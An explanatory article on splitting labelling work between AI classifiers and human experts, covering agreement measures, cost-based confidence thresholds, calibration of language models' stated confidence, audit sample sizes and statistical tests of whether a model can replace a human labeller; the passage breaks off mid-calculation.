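# Tiered deployment of AI classifiers: which labelling tasks can run unsupervised and which need expert review

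## What it means to sort labelling tasks by reliability

Tiered deployment divides labelling work between an AI classifier and human experts. Health agencies, statistical offices and online platforms label large numbers of records so that they can count injuries by cause, advertisements by product or videos by type of violation. Most need several kinds of label on every record, and a classifier that does well on one kind often does badly on another. Under tiered deployment, the organisation assesses the evidence for each kind of label separately to decide how much human review that kind needs.

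The US Bureau of Labor Statistics collects short descriptions of workplace injuries in a yearly survey and converts them into codes. *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) gives a typical example, in which a registered nurse strained their lower back trying to catch a patient who slipped while being helped into a wheelchair. The Bureau gives such a report six codes: occupation (registered nurse), nature of the injury (strain), part of the body (lower back), event (overexertion in catching), source (the patient) and, where there is one, a secondary source. The coder can read the body part directly from the report, but the event takes some interpretation, because the coder has to decide that the catching mattered more than the slip or the lifting. On 1,000 reports, Measure's neural network gave the right body part 91.9% of the time and the right event 69.8% of the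 time.

Each of the six codes is a *feature*, a property that needs a label on every item. The *taxonomy* is the set of allowed labels for the features, with their definitions. It can be as short as yes or no, or it can be very long. *Automated Coding of Worker Injury Narratives* (Measure, 2014) reports 1,400 codes for the source of an injury. The *codebook* holds the written instructions for applying the taxonomy, which are useful in awkward cases. For example, *Application of Machine Learning to Auto-Code Injury Data in the e-CHIRPP System* (Mukhi, McFaull and colleagues, 2025) found that some coders of Canadian emergency department reports had filed injuries at the entrance of a building as indoors and others as outdoors.

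A *classifier* is any program that assigns the labels, whether a statistical model trained on old records or a large language model with the codebook in its instructions. *Reference labels* are the human labels used to score the classifier. For the 1,000 injury reports, three experts in different regions coded each report from scratch, without seeing the original codes, and experts in the national office settled the disagreements. Even this careful procedure cannot fix a taxonomy that doesn't fit the cases being labelled. For example, a worker whose job title is "firefighter/paramedic" fits two occupation codes, but the reference label records only one.

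### The three tiers

Most classifiers produce a score with each label, which users usually treat as the probability that the label is right. A *confidence threshold* is the score above which an organisation accepts a label without review, and *coverage* is the share of items or labels accepted this way. Researchers who code occupations call coverage the "production rate". *Breaking the HISCO Barrier* (2024), a paper on historical job titles, cites an earlier system for German survey answers that illustrates the trade-off between accuracy and coverage. The system was right 65% of the time when it coded every answer, and reaching 90% meant leaving about 40% of the answers to people.

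An *audit sample* is a random sample of machine-labelled items that experts label again to estimate the error rate. The Canadian injury system checks a random selection of coded cases and also flags low-confidence cases for a person to review. The agency needs the random sample to estimate how often the model is wrong when its confidence is high, because the flag only picks out low-confidence cases.

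In the *automated tier*, the model labels a feature on every item, and experts see only audit samples. In the *mixed tier*, the model's label is final if its score clears the threshold, and an expert labels the remaining items. In the *expert tier*, an expert decides every label, with or without a suggestion from the model, often while the definitions are being rewritten.

Gitu, Cerina and colleagues (2026) use the phrase "tiered deployment" for a scheme of this sort in *Evaluating AI models for food and alcohol advertisement classification against human benchmarks*. They had four AI models and about 600 crowd workers label six features of 1,000 Belgian Facebook advertisements, and three dieticians label the same features in 400 of them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, practically every pair of labellers, human or machine, scored above 0.95 on whether an advertisement showed alcohol.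 Two of the dieticians scored only 0.04 on marketing strategies (celebrities, cartoon characters, sponsored events). The researchers would automate the three features that take a single answer: alcohol, target group and type of advertiser. For the three that allow several answers, they would keep the models as supervised assistants and revise some of the label sets. They would not yet rely on the models for untested features, such as tobacco.

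Gitu and colleagues put type of advertiser in the top tier because the models agreed with the dieticians about as well as the dieticians agreed with one another. That placement is doubtful because agreement was only about 0.5 to 0.7, including among the dieticians, and a model can meet this standard on a feature that nobody labels well. Statistical tests of whether a model can replace human labellers formalise the same comparison, so they have the same problem.

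Moving such a feature to the expert tier does not by itself fix it either, because the experts disagree too. A better taxonomy may help. In *AI powered patient records analysis for injury surveillance in children and adolescents*, Feer, Saaro and colleagues (2026) cut a European injury taxonomy from 1,187 labels to 574 and adapted it to children. Agreement between their human labellers, measured by kappa (explained below), then rose from 0.45 to 0.73. New labellers took the second test, which may explain some of the gain.

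### Sorting by feature and sorting by item

The tiers combine two decisions that people often confuse. The first is whether a machine may assign a given feature, such as event codes, at all. An organisation makes this decision rarely, before deployment or after a change of model or taxonomy, and needs evidence about the feature as a whole. The second is which individual event codes should go to an expert. The system makes this decision for each report by comparing the report's score with the threshold.

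Sorting only by feature sends experts easy cases that a classifier could label. The German occupation coder, at 65%, would fail any reasonable test for full automation, yet it could take over roughly 60% of the answers. Sorting only by item has a worse flaw, since it works only where wrong labels get lower scores than right ones. A common substitute for a confidence score is to repeat the question and see whether the answer changes. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026), 46 language-model configurations named the main need in each of 150 synthetic interviews with refugees, seven times per interview. The best models hardly ever changed their answers, and even the top one disagreed with the experts on about 7% of interviews. Sending the unstable answers to a person would have caught few of those errors, perhaps none.

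TikTok's labelling system does both kinds of sorting. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how it sorts by item, using two thresholds. The system accepts a video as a violation when the model's probability is above the upper threshold, accepts it as harmless when the probability is below the lower one, and sends everything in between to human annotators. The labour saved varies by feature. With overall quality held at or above that of purely manual labelling, human labour fell by 27% for sexually suggestive content, 52% for clickbait and 85% for inappropriate promotion. Quality staff also sample the labels the system accepts, at the same rate as human labels.

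*Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?* (2024) first chooses the tasks that suit a model and then the samples to delegate to it, which seems the natural order. It chooses tasks by measuring agreement between different models, which correlated with agreement between models and humans in its data. This measure needs no human labels, but models can also agree because they make the same mistake.

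Marston and colleagues propose setting the amount of review by the label the model assigned, which is finer than sorting by feature but coarser than sorting by item. Interviews labelled "food" or "medical treatment" would get spot checks, and a person would systematically review those labelled physical safety, discrimination, income or water and sanitation, where the models did worse. However, a wrong label can send an interview to the wrong level of review. Several of the models tended to code a refugee whom a clinic had turned away out of prejudice as needing medical treatment, and that interview would get only spot checks. Marston and colleagues acknowledge this risk. An organisation that sorts this way has to audit samples from the labels it trusts as well as from the ones it doubts.

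### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Decisions about features depend heavily on *human agreement*, which is how often independent labellers give the same label. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which they match, but it is easily misread.

Suppose two people each go through 1,000 posts and mark the ones that contain a threat, and they agree on 960. Raw agreement is 96%. How good that is depends on how many posts they marked, since two people marking at random would also agree quite often. If each marks 5% of posts, chance alone gives agreement on 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.5% of them. If each marks half, chance gives 50%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the distance between chance and perfect agreement the labellers have covered:

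$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| | Each marks 5% of posts | Each marks 50% of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Both mark the post | 30 | 480 |
| Only the first labeller marks it | 20 | 20 |
| Only the second labeller marks it | 20 | 20 |
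| Neither marks it | 930 | 480 |
| Raw agreement | 96% | 96% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 90.5% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.58 | 0.92 |

The gap arises because, when threats are rare, most of the 96% agreement comes from the 930 posts that neither labeller marked. At least one labeller marked the other 70 posts, and both marked only 30 of those.

The same thing happens in real data. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports that three domain experts agreed on 92.6% of annotations, but kappa was low because most of the labels were "correct". The paper therefore also gives an adjusted kappa of 0.853, which fixes chance agreement at one half however common each label is. With two labels, the adjusted kappa is twice the raw agreement minus one. It is 0.92 in both columns for the posts above, so it loses the information that kappa adds to raw agreement.

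Another alternative, Gwet's AC1, gives 0.96 in the rare case. Marston and colleagues mention a proposal to prefer it for lopsided categories, where kappa can be misleadingly low. Whether the kappa of 0.58 is misleading here depends on what the labels are for. Both labellers counted 50 threats, so the low kappa matters little to someone who only wants to know how common threats are. Someone who wants to find the threats should take it seriously, because the labellers agreed on fewer than half of the threats that either of them found.

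Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement, and $D_e$ is the disagreement that would result from pairing all the labels at random. For two labellers and complete data, alpha is very close to kappa (also 0.58 and 0.92 here). Alpha can also handle any number of labellers, allow for missing labels and give partial credit. Gitu and colleagues needed partial credit because one dietician might tick both "discount" and "contest" for an advertisement while another ticked only "discount".

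Krippendorff's customary cut-offs are at least 0.80 for reliable data and at least 0.67 for tentative conclusions. These are conventions, and they look arbitrary near the boundary. Marston and colleagues classed a model with an alpha of 0.672 as tentative and one with 0.664 as unreliable, a difference of about one interview in 150. Other authors use different cut-offs. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) advises researchers to escalate to humans or redesign the task when kappa between prompts or between models falls below 0.4, while the protocol for *Algorithmic Noise Adjacency in Cantonese-Language Dementia Education on YouTube* requires at least 0.80 between its two human reviewers. None of these cut-offs is derived from the consequences of a wrong label. Gitu and colleagues also doubt that any standard cut-off suits features with many rare labels, because the number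 of labels and their frequency limit the values that labellers can reach.

### What an overall accuracy figure hides

Kappa and alpha treat the two labellers alike. When one is a classifier and the other supplies the reference labels, the direction of the errors also matters. *Sensitivity* is the share of real threats the classifier marks. *Specificity* is the share of harmless posts it leaves unmarked. *Precision* is the share of marked posts that are real threats.

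If we treat the first labeller in the earlier rare case as the reference and the second as the classifier, accuracy is 96% and specificity is 97.9%, but sensitivity and precision are both 60%. A program that never marked anything would still reach 95% accuracy, with a sensitivity of zero.

Mukhi and colleagues warn that this mistake is easy to make with their own data. For intent (whether someone caused the injury on purpose) and for substance use, dominant codes cover more than 90% of cases, so a model could score well by always predicting them. Their model's 99.2% accuracy on intent is therefore weak evidence that it can identify deliberate injuries, which are presumably the ones a prevention programme most needs to find.

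Averaging accuracy over features hides even more. From the same written accounts, the Canadian model's accuracy was 99.2% on intent, 79.1% on the direct cause of the injury and 41.3% on the third contributing factor. The unweighted average over all 18 variables is 77%, so an agency that required only 75% accuracy from the system as a whole would automate everything, including the third factor, which the model would get wrong more often than right. Pooling all the labels into one count would not help, because the third, fourth and fifth factors together appear in fewer than 1% of records. Unless blanks count as labels, errors on those factors would barely affect the total.

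The same thing can happen within a single feature. Marston and colleagues tested 46 configurations, and 32 cleared the 0.80 cut-off on the main need. They closely examined 14 of the 32 and found that 13 made a disproportionate share of their errors on physical safety. An aid agency that looked only at alpha would have classed the coding as reliable, but could still have misjudged how many people in the camp were afraid of violence.

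## Theory: error costs, confidence thresholds and sample sizes

Expert review costs money and usually removes some errors. Whether it is worth paying for depends on how much harm an error does, which varies a lot between features. A wrong body-part label barely changes a table of injury statistics, while a missed threat can get someone hurt.

Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave the classic rule for this choice. It concerns pattern recognition systems with a *reject option*, which lets them decline to label an item when the label is too likely to be wrong. In the mixed tier, rejected items go to an expert.

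### When a review is worth paying for

Suppose a model's label has probability $p$ of being right, a wrong label costs $C$ and a review costs $r$. Accepting the label then costs $(1-p)C$ on average. Reviewers make mistakes too. If they get a share $e$ of items wrong, a review costs $r + eC$ on average, which is the price of the reviewer's time plus the harm from the reviewer's own errors. Accepting the model's label is at least as cheap when

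$$(1-p)C \le r + eC$$

Dividing by $C$ and rearranging gives the threshold:

$$p \ge 1 - e - \frac{r}{C}$$

Chow's rule is the special case in which reviewers never err. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states it in a form that lets the cost of review vary between items, which is useful if some records take an expert one minute and others take ten. For a review that costs \$1, the thresholds are:

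| Cost of an error | Threshold if reviewers never err | Threshold if reviewers err 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| \$5 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| \$20 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| \$200 | 0.995 | 0.945 |

If reviewers err 5% of the time, the threshold never goes above 0.95, however costly an error is, because beyond that point the model is more reliable than the reviewer. This limit helps organisations that struggle to put a price on a serious error, since moving from \$200 to \$2,000 raises the threshold by less than half a percentage point. Misjudging the reviewers' error rate matters more. If they err 10% of the time, every threshold in the last column falls by five percentage points. Organisations often don't know their reviewers' error rate, although experiments have measured it for some tasks.

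The rule so far gives every error the same cost, but missing a threat may cost far more than a false alarm. Suppose a missed threat costs \$200, a wrongly removed post costs \$5, and a review costs \$1 and is always correct. The platform should then leave a post up without review only if the probability of a threat is below 0.5%, and remove it without review only if the probability is above 80%. A system with two thresholds, like TikTok's, can reflect this difference in costs. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that users rarely know these costs and proposes that they instead limit the share of items on which the classifier abstains.

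### What the rule assumes

The rule assumes that $p$ is a real probability. A model's scores are *calibrated* if 90% of the labels it scores at 0.9 are right, and likewise at every other score. If only 80% of the labels scored at 0.9 are right and each error costs \$20, the organisation accepts labels that cost it \$4 each on average. Sending them to the reviewers above, who err 5% of the time, would have cost an average of \$2 each.

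The rule doesn't need perfect scores, though, only scores that put each label on the correct side of the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether a label's true probability is 0.88 or 0.96, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes. When errors in the scores are large enough to move labels across the threshold, *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that separate thresholds for each label can give a better trade-off than a single one.

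The rule also assumes that reviewers are equally likely to err on every item. This is probably false for most features, because a vague injury report is hard for people too. Suppose the model is 70% likely to be right about such a report and reviewers are 72% likely. With \$20 errors, the rule sends the report to a reviewer because 0.70 is below 0.90. But the \$1 review lowers the chance of an error by only two points, which is worth \$0.40. The rule can also skip worthwhile reviews of items that experts find easy. If the model is 92% likely to be right and an expert almost never errs, a \$1 review is worth about \$1.60, but the rule skips it.

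### Whether stated confidence is calibrated

Users can ask a language model to give a confidence score for each label. This is often the only score they have, because the companies that sell access to the strongest models rarely expose the models' internal probabilities.

The usual summary of calibration is the *expected calibration error*. Researchers group labels by stated confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A value of 0.10 means confidence differs from accuracy by ten percentage points on average.

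The most relevant test for labelling comes from Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*. They gave 19 language models 18 tasks, such as labelling the stance of a tweet or the politeness of a request, and asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 with each label. These are some of their results, as medians over the 15 tasks used for the main comparisons:

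| Model | Expected calibration error | Share of labels with confidence of at least 0.9 | Accuracy of those labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 26% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.073 | 19% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.075 | 10% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.189 | 74% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.233 | 76% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.333 | 86% | 64% |

The same threshold of 0.9 therefore produces very different coverage and error rates for different models. If an organisation switched from Fable 5.1 to Luna and kept its threshold, the error rate among accepted labels would rise from roughly 5% to 36%. The switch might still look like progress, because coverage would rise from about a fifth of its items to most of them.

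Calibration also varies between features for a single model. Ibrahim and Zaki tested Jev, a commercial "decision model" that returns a probability for each allowed label instead of writing text. When Jev's confidence was at least 0.9, its labels were correct 97.5% of the time for types of figurative language and 61% for predicting whether a conversation would turn toxic. The worst case was empathy in peer-support conversations, where 78% of items had a confidence of at least 0.9 but only 38% of those were labelled correctly, about the same as Jev's accuracy on all items.

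The empathy labels were learnable, since an older classifier trained on them had scored 72 out of 100 on a measure that averages over the labels. None of the 19 language models scored above 32. The models probably applied a different definition of empathy from the codebook's. If so, confidence scores can't reveal the problem, because a model can assign high confidence to a label that fits its own definition but not the codebook's. Ibrahim and Zaki recommend checking confidence against a small set of reference labels for each feature before trusting any threshold, which seems right.

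How well a model's confidence matches its accuracy also depends on the difficulty of the task. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, on general knowledge, reading and reasoning questions. The models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. When they had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they put their chance of being right at 34%, when it was actually 10%. If labelling works the same way, using one confidence threshold for all features would accept too many errors on the hard features and send experts too many correct labels on the easy ones.

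A model's accuracy is a poor guide to its calibration. In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) had eight models score texts on 14 properties such as formality and politeness. GPT-5-mini's scores followed the human ones most closely, yet its calibration error was 0.47. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result on 200 multiple-choice questions. Five of 15 models gave worse probabilities than someone who guesses at random and always reports 25%, even though several of the five were reasonably accurate. However, those questions are very different from labelling tasks, and one, for example, asks for the fifth word of a chapter of *Harry Potter*.

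Organisations can recalibrate a model by comparing its stated confidence with its accuracy on a labelled sample and adjusting the scores to match. Wang and colleagues found that this often cut the calibration error from above 0.40 to below 0.03. Much of the improvement did little to help choose which items to review, because most of the methods pushed all the scores towards the model's average accuracy. A model that is right 79% of the time and reports 79% confidence on every item is perfectly calibrated, but reviewers cannot use its scores to decide which items to check.

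Other work suggests that better confidence scores are available. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence score improved calibration by up to 26% and requires no retraining. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activity contains well-calibrated information about their accuracy, but their stated confidence hardly reflects it. Using that information requires access to the model's internals, so it is an option mainly for organisations that run open models themselves.

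### Coverage and guaranteed error rates

An organisation that can't estimate what its errors cost can instead set a maximum error rate and automate as many labels as that allows. Or it can send its experts only as many items as they have time to review and make the error rate on the rest as low as possible. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) proved in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* that both approaches and the cost-based one lead to the same kind of decision rule. Accepting only some of a model's labels is called *selective prediction*.

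The accuracy an organisation gains by giving up coverage depends on how well the scores rank labels by how likely they are to be correct. In their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) note that an accurate ranking is often enough, even when the scores are poor estimates of probability.

Even a perfect ranking has a limit. If a model gets a share $\mu$ of all items wrong and the target for accepted labels is $\alpha$, then the organisation has to send at least

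$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

of the items to people. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, recommends computing this minimum before anything else. The best case is that every withheld label is wrong, and the formula gives the number of wrong labels to withhold before the rest meet the target. The German occupation coder was wrong on 35% of answers, so a target of 10% requires people to code at least 28% of them. In practice it took about 40%, and the other 12 points are the price of an imperfect ranking. For the injury event codes, on which Measure's network was wrong 30% of the time, a 5% target would send at least 27% of reports to experts.

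"Error rate" can mean several things when experts review only some of a model's labels. Suppose a model labels 10,000 items and gets 1,000 wrong. Experts review the 4,000 least confident labels, which include 700 of the errors. The other 6,000 labels are accepted without review, and 300 of them are wrong. The error rate is 5% among accepted labels and, if the experts make no errors, 3% in the finished dataset. The share of the model's errors that were not reviewed is 30%. An organisation should check which of these rates a method controls before comparing it with another method. It should also account for the experts' errors. If they get 5% of their 4,000 items wrong, they add 200 errors, and the error rate in the finished dataset rises from 3% to 5%.

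Setting a permanent threshold by finding the lowest one that meets the target on a labelled sample tends to be too optimistic, since that threshold may have met the target by luck. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) notes that classical selective prediction doesn't generally guarantee the error rate among accepted labels.

Conformal prediction uses a labelled sample to produce sets of candidate labels that are guaranteed to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. *Conformal risk control* extends this guarantee to other kinds of error. Its standard form needs a measure of error that never rises as the threshold rises. The error rate among accepted labels can rise, because a higher threshold can remove a larger share of the right labels than of the wrong ones.

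Kotte describes a version that avoids this problem. Experts label a random sample, and the procedure tests thresholds from the highest down. At each one, it adds a margin for sampling error to the error rate among the accepted labels in the sample and checks whether the total is within the target. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. If later items come from the same population as the sample, the true error rate among accepted labels stays within the target with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

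With 500 accepted labels in the sample and a 90% guarantee, the simplest margin is 5.5 points. A 10% target then allows an observed error rate of at most 4.5%, and a 5% target is out of reach even if all 500 labels are right. Tighter margins help somewhat. Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target. At strict targets, 51 could be certified with the simplest margin and 80 with the tightest. Most of the failures were due mainly to the models, which were fairly small and had error rates far above the targets, rather than to the margin.

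The bigger weakness is the assumption that new items resemble the sample. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another. In 14 of the 16 cases where the model's overall error rate on the new dataset was above the target, the error rate among accepted labels was too. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish rejecting an item because it is ambiguous from rejecting it because it is unlike anything in the training data. Most classifiers' confidence scores only help with ambiguity, so a report of an injury from a new kind of product can get a wrong code with a high score.

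*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that handles changing data by adjusting the threshold as labels come in. Experts review every label below the threshold and a random few above it. Each error that a spot check finds above the threshold raises it, and each error found below lowers it slightly. With 5% spot checks and a goal of letting at most 10% of errors escape, each increase is 170 times the size of each decrease, partly because each error found in a spot check represents about 20 errors above the threshold. The method keeps the share of errors that escape near the goal in the long run, without assuming that the scores are calibrated or that the data stay the same.

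This guarantee is strong, and it seems more useful than a threshold fixed at the start for a system that runs for years. It is looser for features where errors are rare, because it becomes tight only after many errors. Gibbs and colleagues also assume that the auditor is always right. In their tests on labelling political bias and stance, the share of escaped errors was generally close to the target.

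*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) controls the error rate of the finished dataset and adds a slower reasoning model as a middle option between a cheap model and people. Two thresholds determine which of the three labels each item. On a set of mathematics problems, the method cut costs by 79% compared with using only people and kept errors below 5%. Treating the human label as correct is safer for mathematics problems, which have definite answers, than for marketing strategies or empathy.

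*Learning to defer* accounts for reviewers being better at some items than others. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits the idea to Madras and colleagues and describes it as including the expert's decisions in the cost function that the system minimises. The system can then keep items that are hard for everyone and pass on those that are hard only for the model. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) extends this to choosing among several experts and deciding what information each should see. Training usually requires individual experts' answers as well as reference labels for the same items, which many organisations don't have. Learning to defer also doesn't guarantee an error rate by itself, and Gibbs and colleagues note that its reliability depends on how well the learned routing works on new data.

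### How many items to audit

A simpler way to decide whether a feature belongs in the automated tier is to draw an audit sample. Suppose experts check $n$ labels and find no errors. If the true error rate is $q$, a clean sample has probability $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $q$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the *rule of three*, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A sample of 100 with no errors supports the claim that the error rate is below 3%, and a sample of 300 with no errors supports the claim that it is below 1%. One error in 100 raises the upper bound to about 4.7%, and two raise it to about 6.2%.

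Good features can also fail an audit when the sample is small. If the true error rate is 1%, a sample of 100 labels contains no errors only 37% of the time. To show that such a feature's error rate is below 3%, an agency would do better to audit 300 labels and allow up to three errors. The feature would pass that test about 65% of the time.

Testing many features creates the opposite risk, that some will pass by luck. If 20 features each have a true error rate of 3%, about one will produce a sample of 100 labels with no errors. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives a formula for other confidence levels. To be 95% sure that no feature passes by luck, an agency with 20 features would need a bound of about $6/n$ on each feature's error rate. It would therefore need 200 error-free labels per feature to support the claim that each error rate is below 3%.

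The audit sample has to match the claim being tested, so for a feature in the mixed tier it should come from the labels the model assigned without review. For a rare label, the audit should test the share of real cases the model misses, not its overall error rate. If 2% of posts contain threats, a random sample of 300 posts contains about six. Even if the model caught all six, it could still be missing up to 39% of threats. Supporting a claim that the model misses fewer than 3% of threats takes about 100 real threats, and finding them at random means labelling about 5,000 posts.

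Auditors also have to notice the errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging the safety of medical treatments, advises readers of a study that found no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. The same question applies to an audit that finds no errors. If auditors overlook half of the model's mistakes, finding none in a sample of 100 supports only the claim that the error rate is below 6%. This is a reason to have auditors label the items without seeing the model's answers.

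### Accuracy across several fields

A feature can pass its audit and still leave many records with an error somewhere. Suppose each of four fields is 97% accurate, the level that one system for cancer registries requires. If errors in different fields are independent, all four are right in

$$0.97^4 = 88.5\%$$

of records. To have all four right in 97% of records, each field would need to be about 99.2% accurate. Independence is close to the worst case. If errors never fell on the same record, 88% of records would be fully correct, and if they always did, 97% would be.

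This matters when analysts combine fields. If the errors of Measure's network were independent, it would get both the body part and the event right for only about 64% of injury reports. A table of injuries by body part could be good enough to publish while a table of back injuries caused by overexertion was not. The organisation should therefore set its accuracy target for the tables it plans to produce and work back to the accuracy each field needs.

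### How errors distort counts and trends

Many organisations care more about how common something is than about individual labels. False positives and false negatives can cancel out in a count. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a model acting as a judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, and the estimated rate changed by only four points. However, this cancellation is a matter of luck and usually fails for rare labels.

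If the true share of posts with threats is $\theta$, a classifier reports a share of

$$p = \text{sensitivity} \times \theta + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \theta)$$

If 2% of posts contain threats, a classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% will flag 6.7% of posts, made up of 1.8 points of real threats and 4.9 points of false alarms. If the true share doubles to 4%, the flagged share rises by only 25%, to 8.4%. The same classifier would give an accurate count if a third of posts contained threats, because false alarms and misses would then be equally common.

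Confidence thresholds can make such distortions worse if the organisation discards uncertain items instead of reviewing them. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5-nano label sentences from US central bank minutes as favouring tighter or looser monetary policy, then estimated how strongly this stance moved with inflation. The estimate was 0.086 with human labels and 0.048 with the model's labels. Dropping the sentences that the model labelled with low confidence, which was supposed to improve the data, reduced it further to 0.026. This was one case with only 37 documents, but the risk is general, since sentences labelled with high confidence may differ from the rest.

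Solving the formula above for the true share gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives in this way:

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

A reported 6.7% becomes $(0.067 - 0.05)/0.85 = 2\%$, and a reported 8.4% becomes 4%. The correction adjusts the overall count without changing any individual label, so it doesn't help a moderator who needs to find the threats. If experts review some of the labels, the formula must use the sensitivity and specificity of the final labels, after review.

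For rare labels, the corrected share depends heavily on specificity. If the true specificity is 96% and the platform assumes 95%, a true share of 2% comes out as 0.8%. Measuring a specificity of about 95% to within one point takes around 1,800 harmless posts with reference labels. Smaller samples can give impossible estimates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* estimated specificity on one dataset from only three labels, and three of its four corrected rates there were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) based its specificity estimate on 94 pairs of review comments, of which the model misjudged three. It sets corrected shares to zero when the reported share is below 3.2%, and its confidence intervals account for the uncertainty about sensitivity and specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also provides a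 confidence interval, and a method for dividing the labelling effort to shorten the interval.

The correction fails for a classifier that barely responds to what it is meant to detect. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the denominator is then close to zero, so small sampling errors produce huge changes in the result. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated check on customer-service agents that reported no defects in one set of conversations. No correction can recover the true rate from that result, because a check that misses every defect would report the same number whether defects were rare or common.

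Drift is probably the most serious problem for an organisation that tracks trends. The correction works only if sensitivity and specificity stay constant, and they can change when the model, the codebook or the mix of content does. Suppose the true share of threats stays at 2%, but specificity falls from 95% to 93% because the classifier mislabels a new slang phrase as a threat. The reported share rises to 8.7%, which the correction, still using the old figures, reduces to 4.3%. The platform would announce that threats had more than doubled when their true share had not changed.

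The remedy is a fresh audit sample for each period. PPI++, an alternative estimator that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also examines, uses such a sample directly. It takes the share of threats that experts find in the sample and adjusts it using the difference between the classifier's reported shares in the whole dataset and in the sample. If the sample is a random draw from the same period, a change in the classifier's error rates affects both reported shares alike and creates no false trend. When the classifier is poor, the estimator gives it little weight and relies mostly on the experts' labels, so the organisation gains little from the millions of items labelled only by the classifier.

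## Statistical tests of whether a model can replace a human labeller

An audit sample shows how often a model disagrees with an expert, but experts also disagree with one another. A model that matches an expert's event code on 80% of injury reports is doing badly if a second expert would match 95% of them, and well if a second expert would match only 75%. A claim that a model "matches human level" therefore needs an agreement rate for humans as well as for the model. It also needs a statistical test, because a gap of a few points on 100 items can easily arise by chance.

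The claim also has to specify which human the model would replace. This could be a typical labeller (a random member of the group that would otherwise do the work), a trained expert, or a panel that settles disagreements by vote or discussion. If three labellers each get a yes-or-no feature right 90% of the time and make their errors independently, their majority vote is right 97.2% of the time. An agency that uses one such labeller per record would therefore gain accuracy by switching to a model that is right 93% of the time, but an agency that sends every record to the panel would lose accuracy. Many published accuracy figures compare a model with a panel's labels, so they can make the model look worse than the people it would replace.

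### The Alternative Annotator Test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposed a test that compares a model with a typical human labeller. The model and at least three people label the same items, usually 50 to 100. The researcher then leaves out each person in turn and checks whether the model or that person agrees better with the remaining people.

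On each item, the model and the excluded labeller each receive a score equal to the share of the remaining labellers who chose the same label. If two remaining labellers both chose "overexertion" for an injury report, and the model did too but the excluded labeller chose "fall", the model scores 1 and the excluded labeller scores 0. If the two remaining labellers disagree, and the model matches one while the excluded labeller matches the other, the model and the excluded labeller each score 0.5 and the item is a tie.

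Let $d$ be 1 on items where the labeller scores higher, −1 where the model does, and 0 for ties. The average, $\bar d$, is the labeller's net lead. Because a model is much cheaper than a person, the test allows the labeller a lead of up to a margin $\varepsilon$ and checks whether the true lead is smaller than that:

$$t = \frac{\bar d - \varepsilon}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of $d$ and $n$ is the number of items. Suppose that on 100 items the model is strictly better on 12, the labeller is strictly better on 8, and they tie on 80. Then $\bar d$ is −0.04 and $s$ is about 0.448. With a margin of 0.1,

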